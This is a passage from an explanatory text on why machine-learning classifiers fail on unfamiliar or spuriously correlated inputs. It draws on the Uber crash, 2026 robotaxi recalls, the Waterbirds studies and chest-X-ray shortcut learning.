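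A person who sees a strange object can say that they do not recognise it. A standard classifier has no such option, because of its last step. The network computes a score $s_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called *softmax* converts the scores into confidences:

$$c_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

An image classifier's confidences in its labels add up to 100 percent, whatever the picture shows. An even split between the labels would be preferable for a picture unlike any in training. But *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give one label high confidence when the input is far from the training data.

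A *ReLU network* consists of units that each compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, and otherwise output zero. Because each unit is either off or linear, the network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. Multiplying an input by a larger and larger factor moves it away from the training data in a straight line, and eventually it enters a region that it never leaves. There, each label's score changes at a constant rate, so unless two labels have the same rate, one label's lead grows without limit. With two labels, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73 percent, a lead of 5 gives 99.3 percent and a lead of 10 gives 99.995 percent. Hein and colleagues showed that confidence approaches 100 percent from almost every starting point.

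The theorem is about inputs very far from the training data, which a camera cannot produce because its pixel values have a maximum. An image of a person pushing a bicycle is not that far away, so the theorem does not predict high confidence for this or any other particular missing case on the road. It does show that confidence does not have to fall as inputs become stranger. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on images of artificial noise, which lowered their confidence on many other unfamiliar inputs. But a network trained this way is still a patchwork of linear functions, so the theorem still applies to it.

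### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had computed from moment to moment.

Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software first classed her as a vehicle, then switched several times between that and "other", its category for unknown objects. It then classed her as a bicycle, as "other" and as a bicycle again. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It mostly predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

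The software did not place the woman in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the car struck her at 39 mph. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. It was also designed not to brake at full force if that would only soften a collision. The operator, who was there to intervene, had been looking down for most of the six seconds before impact, while her phone streamed a television show.

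The early detection gave the car ample room to stop. Even with Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, a car at that speed needs a little over 40 metres. But the software did not correctly identify the object or predict its path. The NTSB reports that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could recognise pedestrians, but away from a crosswalk it did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from their movement, and only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

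People at Uber had seen and imagined pedestrians crossing between junctions, but the software's design left them out, so rarity does not explain this gap. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for jaywalkers. The test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If nobody had crossed between junctions on those drives, the rule of three would have put the rate below about one in 17,000 drives. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along some 500 feet of the road, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

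The role of the training data is less clear. A classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles might well switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but this is an inference. The NTSB gives two slightly different accounts. In one passage, it writes that the system never classed her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Its later analysis is more careful. It attributes the wrong class to the general difficulty of identifying objects, and the wrong predicted path to the missing goal and the lost tracking history.

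Uber's fixes were mostly design changes. The revised software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, kept an object's history when its class changed, and braked to make a collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's built-in emergency braking on. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, this braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that an independent safeguard could have made up for the gap even if Uber had never found it.

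### Smoke, an obstructed officer and a flood

Three recalls of driverless taxis in 2026 show different ways a system can fail in an unusual scene. Zoox, which Amazon owns, described one in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. On 20 June an empty Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene that was behind heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The taxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

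Zoox described this as a failure of perception. The training data may have contained little smoke, but Zoox left the form's field for the cause blank. The missing cones may also explain the failure. If the software normally recognised emergency scenes by their cones, it may have had no training example of a scene without them, or it may have learned to rely on the wrong cue. Zoox had anticipated smoke, since it wrote that its update "enhances existing capability" to detect it.

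Zoox also reported that it had found no other event of this kind. In Good–Turing estimation, kinds of events seen only once, like this smoke-covered fire scene, are a sign that other kinds remain unseen. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a single event in $n$ trips is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about $4.7/n$. Zoox's count covers only its own small fleet. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US vehicle-safety official had said a week earlier that driverless cars were interfering with emergency workers in a "clear pattern".

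In November Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, issued a recall over junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying a police officer and something then temporarily obstructed the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). It covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

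The car had recognised the officer and responded to the signals. On this account, the trouble began when the officer was out of view, so the software needed to retain the earlier instruction. Uber's software had likewise lost information by discarding the woman's earlier positions. Officers at junctions and passing lorries are both common, but training data could contain thousands of each without one sequence in which a lorry hides an officer in the middle of a signal. Waymo's data may have had such a gap, but this is an inference, and a fault in the program's memory could have caused the same collision. An NHTSA crash report describes a Waymo car that stopped where police were directing traffic in Austin in May, then drove into the junction and collided with a passenger car. The report does not establish that this was the crash behind the recall.

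Waymo's flood recall differs from the smoke case because the car detected the hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, "and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for such water without stopping. The error was in the car's response to the water, so training the detector on more pictures of floods would not have helped.

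However, a learned driving policy can have its own gaps in training data. If it learns from recordings of human drivers, most of those with water on the road will show people slowing down and carrying on, because the water is usually shallow. Few will show a driver stopping at a deep flood and turning back. This could explain the car's behaviour, but so could a badly chosen rule or speed threshold, and Waymo did not state the cause either.

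Perception failures are not always easy to separate from decision failures. Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars entered freeway construction zones because of both wrong priorities and a failure to recognise the zone.

### Whether more data closes the gaps

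Collecting more data at random is a slow way to fill in missing rare cases. To get 100 examples of a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 scenes, engineers need about ten million scenes. For a hazard a hundred times rarer, they need about a billion.

Extra examples also bring smaller and smaller gains. Udandarao, Prabhu, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal or object, appeared in five large collections of captioned pictures from the web. They then measured how well 34 models trained on such collections handled each concept. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

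$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of examples})$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore produced roughly the same gain in accuracy. If that gain were ten percentage points, raising accuracy on a concept from 40 to 70 percent would take a thousand times as many examples. The pattern persisted when Udandarao and colleagues controlled for the similarity between test and training images. They also built a test of 290 rare concepts, on which the models did much worse than on ImageNet.

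These were general models of web pictures, so the slope $b$ for a driving system could be quite different. Baniodeh, Goel, Ettinger and colleagues (2025) studied driving in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, using 500,000 hours of recordings. Their models improved at predicting how traffic would move and at planning a route through it, following a power law in training compute. This is good evidence that scale improves driving on average, but not that it closes any particular gap.

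The logarithmic relationship is a strong reason to choose which data to collect. Going from 10 examples of a rare hazard to 1,000 should improve performance on that hazard as much as going from a million examples to a hundred million improves performance on a common one. The rare hazard requires only 990 more pictures. If it appears in one of every 100,000 scenes, random collection would need 99 million scenes to supply them, but engineers who know which hazard they need could put a mattress on a test track and film it in an afternoon. Those 990 pictures would be far more alike than pictures from 990 chance encounters.

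The National Academies recommend doing such targeted collection in repeated rounds. Engineers gather a first set of data, compare its variation with an analysis of the conditions in which the system will operate, and then specify what to collect next. For systems that learn to control a vehicle, the Academies describe a first phase in which people drive and a second in which early versions of the controller drive, which adds situations that a human driver would rarely get into. The second phase may need a test range or a realistic simulator to be safe.

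Targeted collection changes the mix of cases in the data. If engineers raise the share of wheelchair users in the training set from 0.5 to 10 percent, the set no longer represents the town, and they need the importance weights described earlier to correct an average error measured on the same mix. The Good–Turing estimate also no longer applies, so engineers need a separate random sample to estimate how much is still missing.

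### Simulating what nobody has filmed

A simulator can produce scenes that would be too rare, expensive or dangerous to film. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a video-generating model to make difficult driving scenes, and found that adding them to real training data improved lane detection, object detection and learned driving. However, simulated smoke, for example, may differ from real smoke in ways that matter to a network. Training on a lot of it would then replace the gap in coverage with a distribution shift between the training data and real conditions.

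A more basic objection is that engineers can simulate only what they have imagined. The National Academies consider it a key challenge for designers to anticipate how novelty will enter the conditions in which a system operates. Hogan's commentary on the November recalls, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, makes a similar point about police officers who direct traffic. Hogan argues that driving is partly social and that the possible misunderstandings are endless. The officer might disappear from view, turn out not to be an officer, or send the car onto a road where it is not allowed to drive. Hogan expects companies to solve such problems as they encounter them, "recall by recall".

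The objection is right, but it seems to explain few of these cases. Uber's operator training covered jaywalkers, Zoox's software already had some ability to detect smoke, and Waymo's car detected the flood. Only the obstructed officer looks like something Waymo may not have thought of, and even that combines two familiar things. If engineers list ten factors with four values each, they have imagined only 40 values, but a simulator can combine them into 1,048,576 scenes, including many that nobody would have thought to write down. It cannot build a scene that depends on a factor missing from the list. These cases also come from investigations and recalls, and hindsight makes any accident easier to imagine.

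Simulating a situation does not supply the correct response to it either. Simulated floods would have improved Waymo's cars only if someone had also decided what depth of water should make a car stop, and had trained or programmed the cars accordingly.

Companies therefore often begin by keeping their vehicles away from conditions missing from the training data. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its vehicles out of conditions with a raised risk of flooding on fast roads. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. Zoox strengthened its measures for avoiding active fires and released new software 25 days after the incident. Such restrictions narrow the operational design domain. They work only if the company can predict where the hazard will be, and weather-based controls would not predict flooding from a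 burst water main on a dry day.

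## Spurious correlations: why networks learn the wrong cue

Filling gaps in the training data will not fix a network that uses the wrong part of each picture, like the detector that relied on zebra crossings to find pedestrians.

### What makes a correlation spurious

A cue's safety depends on whether its link to the label holds across *environments*, the different conditions in which data arise, such as towns, seasons or cameras. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) calls a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. In the paper's example, 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90 percent in another. Cows look the same in both countries, but the link between cows and grass varies, and it disappears when cows are photographed on a beach.

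Let $p_e(y\mid c)$ be the probability of label $y$ given cue $c$ in environment $e$. The correlation is stable if

$$p_e(y\mid c)=p_{e'}(y\mid c)$$

for every pair of environments in which the system will work. It is spurious if it holds in the training data but changes substantially in some of those environments. The word "substantially" matters because few real cues pass the strict test. Even a faint shadow on an X-ray indicates disease more reliably in a hospital than at a screening clinic.

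Arjovsky and colleagues also give a numerical example in which the spurious cue is an effect of the quantity to predict:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance }1$$

If $\sigma^2=10$, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself, with a mean squared error of 10. The best prediction from both cues is $0.09X_1+0.91X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.91, so a procedure that minimises average loss will put nearly all the weight on $X_2$. When $\sigma^2=20$, the best weights become 0.05 and 0.95, but the best weight for $X_1$ alone is still 1. If a broken sensor sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction from both cues is wrong by about 900,000, while the prediction from $X_1$ alone is as good as before.

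Spurious correlations differ from noise because they also hold in new data from the same source. In a set of 20 pictures, most of the pedestrians might wear red by chance. A network that relied on red would do badly on new pictures from the same streets, so an ordinary test set would expose the problem. The link between pedestrians and zebra crossings also holds in the new pictures, so the same test set would not reveal that a network relied on crossings.

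They also differ from *confounding*, in which a third factor causes both the cue and the label. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of studies that linked baldness in men to symptomatic COVID infections, where age plausibly explains both. Baldness might predict infection fairly well in a whole town but hardly at all among recruits of the same age, so the cue is unstable. Confounding can also produce a reliable cue. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon. Statisticians call this correlation spurious because neither causes the other, but a model could still use one to predict the other fairly well, so by the definition used here it is a reliable non-causal cue.

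Bell and Wang found that few machine-learning papers use the causal definition of spuriousness. Researchers instead ask whether a cue is relevant to the task, whether it generalises, whether a person would use it, or whether it does harm. These criteria can conflict. For example, a cue may generalise well even though no person would use it.

### Is snow a wrong cue for a husky?

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Snow was a spurious cue, since huskies also stand in snow, but on 60 further pictures the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

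Snow can be a spurious cue for huskies even if huskies always live in snow. That premise fixes the probability of snow given a husky, but the classifier needs the probability of a husky given snow, which depends on what else lives there. If huskies appear in 90 of every 100 snowy pictures in one region and in 30 of every 100 where wolves are common, snow is a spurious cue. It would be an acceptable cue if the association held everywhere the classifier was going to work.

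The cue must also hold in all conditions of use, including when a husky is on a vet's table. Engineers can ensure this by restricting the operational design domain, but then the cue is only as reliable as the restriction.

If every husky in the training data is in snow and no other animal is, the data cannot show whether a network should rely on the snow or the husky's shape, because both fit the labels equally well. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed training networks to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes, this works only if the spurious correlation varies between those environments. Sometimes a single environment is enough. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that if grass predicts cows in only 80 percent of pictures, the exceptions already show that "cow" does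 not mean grass. The same reasoning would discard the cow's own features if a few pictures labeled "cow" contained no cow. The husky pictures have no exceptions, so engineers have to choose the cue from what they know about dogs. In a safety-critical system, they should assume that the spurious correlation will stop holding.

### A wrong rule with 95 percent accuracy

Suppose a set of pictures has two labels and two backgrounds, and the background agrees with the label in 95 percent of them. A network that uses only the background is right only when the two agree, so its accuracy equals the share of pictures in which they do. It scores 95 percent on a test set from the same source. If the background becomes independent of the label, and both backgrounds are equally common, it scores 50 percent. The table compares this network with one that uses only the outline of the object and is right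 93 percent of the time against any background.

| Test pictures | Background agrees with label | Accuracy using background | Accuracy using outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Background independent of label | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| Background contradicts label | 0% | 0% | 93% |

Engineers who chose between the two networks by their scores on the matching test set would choose the one that uses the background.

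Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fitted the training data, based on shape, location and the number of white pixels, and nothing in the data identified shape as the intended one.

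A larger dataset with the same biases does not remove such shortcuts, since most cows will still be on grass. The misleading cue can also be part of the object. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant".

### Simple features win

When the outline indicates the correct label only 93 percent of the time, a network can improve its accuracy by also using the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for one class of models that there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious cue and test loss, so using the cue can improve performance on data that resembles the training data. This trade-off does not explain why networks rely on such cues even when the core feature alone would classify every picture correctly.

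One explanation is *simplicity bias*, a tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) called a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as that feature allows. They made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label, but the digit was much simpler.

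Four standard image networks learned to classify these pictures with 100 percent accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that shuffling the photographs among the pictures hardly changed the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits left the networks unable to tell the classes apart. One of the networks reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

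A bias toward simple features can even lower accuracy on data that resembles the training set. Shah and colleagues built an artificial dataset with one simple feature that predicted the label 95 percent of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. Small networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 95 percent right. The same networks reached 100 percent when the data didn't include that feature.

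### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain how a feature that a network learns early can stop it from learning others. Let $m$ be the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The usual loss for two labels is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the strength with which a picture pushes on the scores during training is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

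At the start of training, $m$ is about zero, so each picture's effect on the weight updates is scaled by 0.5. This factor shrinks as the picture's score improves, no matter which feature improved it.

If the background agrees with the label in 95 of 100 pictures and the network learns the background first, its weight on the background grows until the 95 agreeing pictures and the 5 exceptions push equally hard in opposite directions, at $|m|=\ln 19\approx 2.94$. Each agreeing picture then pushes with a strength of 0.05 and each exception with 0.95. All 100 still push towards a core feature that always agrees with the label, but their total push has fallen from 50 to 9.5. Half of that remaining push comes from the five exceptions, which a large network can fit by memorising irrelevant details of each one.

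Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified, linearised network with two features. If the features are coupled in a certain way and feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of feature 1 in the data and $z_2^*$ is the fully trained network's response to feature 2. Making feature 1 stronger therefore weakens what the network learns about feature 2. They also trained a network on points in a plane that a straight line could not quite separate, and it learned a curved boundary that used both directions. A slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes. The network then learned a nearly straight boundary through the gap and ignored one direction, even with longer training.

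### The max-margin argument in two dimensions

Networks also rely on spurious cues that are no simpler than the core feature, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the cause in tasks that should be easy. In the easiest task, each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, a core feature $x_c$ that always equals the label, and a spurious cue $x_s$ that equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Every example therefore lies at one of the four corners of a square.

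A linear classifier computes $w_cx_c+w_sx_s$ and answers with the sign. The *max-margin* classifier leaves the widest possible gap between its boundary and the nearest points, and under certain conditions training approaches it if it runs for ever. To find it, one looks for the smallest weights, in terms of $w_c^2+w_s^2$, that give every point a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$w_c+w_s\ge 1\ \text{(cue agrees)},\qquad w_c-w_s\ge 1\ \text{(cue disagrees)}.$$

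Adding the two conditions gives $w_c\ge 1$, so the smallest weights are $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$. As long as there is at least one exception on each side, the classifier ignores the cue however often it agrees with the label, whereas networks in practice rely on such cues.

Unlike the four points, real pictures vary in how clearly they show the core feature. The group in which the cue agrees is much larger, so it will probably contain harder cases. Suppose the hardest of these has a core feature of only 0.2 in the correct direction, while all the exceptions have 1. The first condition becomes $0.2w_c+w_s\ge 1$. Without the cue, $w_c$ must be at least 5, so the gap on each side of the boundary is at most 0.2. With the cue, the smallest weights are $w_c=1.67$ and $w_s=0.67$, and the gap is 0.56. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the cue, although the core feature alone could classify every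 example. When the cue is misleading, this classifier misclassifies every example with a core feature below 0.4, including the hard case it got right during training.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a *geometric skew*. On handwritten digits and small photographs, they found that the weights a max-margin classifier needs grow with the number of training examples. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by the core feature, divided by the size needed for all the data. For a cue with values $\pm 1$, they prove that

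$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_s\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

As exceptions become rarer, $r$ approaches zero and the lower limit on $w_s$ approaches 1. In the numerical example, $r=1/5$, and the weight of 0.67 lies between the limits of 0.11 and 4.

Even the original four points can cause trouble, because real training stops after a finite time. The first step changes the cue weight $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ times as much as the core weight, which is 0.9 times as much when $p=0.95$. With a loss of $e^{-m}$, the cue weight then settles near $\tfrac12\ln 19\approx 1.47$, while the core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. After 1,000 units of time the core weight is about 6, so the classifier gets all four points right, but a misleading cue four or five times as strong as in training would change its answer. Halving the cue weight relative to the core weight would take more than 400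 times as long.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*. To isolate it, they took a set of images in which the cue agreed with the label half the time and misled half the time, then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue. The researchers also show that linear classifiers on these easy tasks don't rely on the cue when both skews are absent. They expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways too.

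### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds to measure how much networks rely on backgrounds. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, giving four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95 percent of waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of landbirds are on land. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy on every group. The average accuracy weights the groups by their share of the training data, and the *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

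A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way classified every training picture correctly. On test pictures, its accuracy averaged 97.3 percent but was only 60.0 percent on the group where it did worst. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training data, so a 40 percent error rate on them would lower the average by only half a percentage point.

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with *group DRO*, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. They also tried a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a network from memorising its training set. The results on test pictures, in percent, were:

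| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |

With ordinary training, the penalty greatly reduced performance on the worst group. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and because they contributed so little to the average loss, training did little to correct its errors on them. Group DRO prevented that, but it requires someone to identify the background as a possible problem and label it in every training picture.

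Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably. Some of the dataset's original labels are wrong, so the paper also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

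### Do larger networks rely on the cue more?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger networks can make more errors on rare groups, even when those groups get extra weight in the loss so that each group counts equally. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of which showed blond men. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent, but the error passed 60 percent in networks large enough to fit all the training data, even though average error fell with size. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4 percent.

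According to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. Suppose that in Waterbirds the bird were too unclear to classify in 10 percent of the training pictures. A network that relied on the bird would have to memorise about 480 pictures, while one that relied on the background would have to memorise only the 240 in which the background doesn't match the bird. A small network cannot memorise those 240, so if training gives them extra weight, it has to use the bird.

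*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that under ordinary training, without the extra weights, larger networks did no worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds, where a 152-layer network had about 18 percent less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Networks that started from random weights did not improve with size.

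The two results are compatible. Increasing a network's size lowers accuracy on the worst group when engineers give extra weight to rare groups and the network is large enough to memorise them anyway. In ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group is poor at any size, and large pretrained networks probably owe their advantage to pretraining.

### Networks often encode the core feature but underweight it

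A network that mislabels a waterbird on land may still have learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation, then tested them on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

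| Background agrees with label in training | Usual test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land recognised birds almost as well as other networks once the background was replaced with grey. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If the bird contributes 2 points towards "waterbird" and a land background contributes 3 points against, the total is −1 and the network misclassifies the bird. On a grey background, the bird's 2 points are enough for a correct classification.

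The fault in a network that relies on a spurious cue lies largely in how its last layer weights the features, so engineers may be able to repair it without retraining it to learn the core feature. To find the fault and correct the weights, they need images in which the correlation is broken. A good score on images with plain backgrounds is no evidence that a network will use the core feature when a strong spurious cue contradicts it.

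These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned about birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks without pretraining, on pictures like the digits and photographs used by Shah and colleagues. A simple classifier trained on the features from the network's final layers could nearly always recover the core feature when the cue was right 95 or 99 percent of the time. It failed when the cue was always right and the core feature was much more complex, as with digits above cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues had found total reliance on a cue that was right only 95 percent of the time, but in artificial data with far more complicated features than these.

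*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that if the core feature is noisier than the cue, ordinary training can also leave a network with worse features than it had after pretraining. Harm from spurious cues can extend beyond the last layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that it was spread across the network, with earlier layers mostly encoding the cue and later ones mostly losing the core feature.

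### Large pretrained and multimodal models

Researchers disagree about how much this problem persists in models that train on billions of pictures or most of the public web. Two benchmarks from 2025 found that it persists in *multimodal* models, which take both pictures and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about real pictures that the model GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, then used synthetic pictures to identify which errors spurious correlations had caused. It found 124 types of misleading cue. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1 percent of the resulting multiple-choice questions correctly.

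The benchmark consists of cases that a strong model had already got wrong, so that figure does not show how often such errors occur. The models tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, and accuracy rose even on types of cue that those examples did not include. Much of the reliance on spurious cues was therefore avoidable.

*SpurLens* (2025) asked multimodal models whether each picture in the Waterbirds dataset showed a waterbird. All of them did noticeably better when the background matched the bird, although none had trained on that dataset. But the birds are pasted onto the backgrounds, and *SpurLens* warns that the odd look of the pictures may cause some of the errors.

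The strongest counterevidence comes from language models. *Belief-Sim* (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to predict how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, then removed possible shortcuts from the input and counted how often the answer changed. When only the last part of the model had been trained on the task, almost no answers changed. When the whole model had been fine-tuned, the highest rate of change the paper highlights was 11 percent. This test can detect only shortcuts that the researchers thought to remove. *SPELUNKA* (2026), an automated search that doesn't need shortcuts to be specified in advance, found unanticipated associations in models that match pictures with text.

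Letting a model reason for longer does not reliably help either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, the most informative of which was hours of study. Some models, including Claude Opus 4, did worse with longer reasoning, and an analysis of their predictions showed that they relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Others had mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved.

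The recent evidence on model size is more consistent. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models from 16 families and found that the amount and curation of training data predicted robustness more reliably than other design choices. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined versions of the language model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had learned accidental correlations from those examples, such as leaving out the usual friendly opening when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest version did this most consistently, but the largest was still clearly affected.

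Large pretrained models therefore seem less dependent on any one cue than the networks of 2020, but size alone does not make them safe. Engineers who adapt such a model for a shuttle or a hospital usually fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset of their own. If nearly every pedestrian in that dataset is on a zebra crossing, the model can learn during fine-tuning to rely on the crossing to detect pedestrians.

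## Spurious cues in medical AI

Medical images carry traces of where and how hospital staff took them, such as a technician's marker in the corner or a tube in the patient's chest. If a trace tends to accompany a diagnosis, a model can learn to use it as a shortcut in place of signs of the disease itself. The best evidence comes from chest X-rays, and most of it is reported as *AUC*. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

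### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2 percent of the NIH's and 1.0 percent of Indiana's. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

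It would be natural to conclude that the network became worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana. But its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it was no better at home. The pooled score was higher because a pooled test also rewards a network for telling the two hospitals apart. Judging by the overall rates, about 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, but only 20 percent of the other images did. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with ties counting half, therefore has an AUC of about

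$$\frac{1+0.92-0.20}{2}=0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

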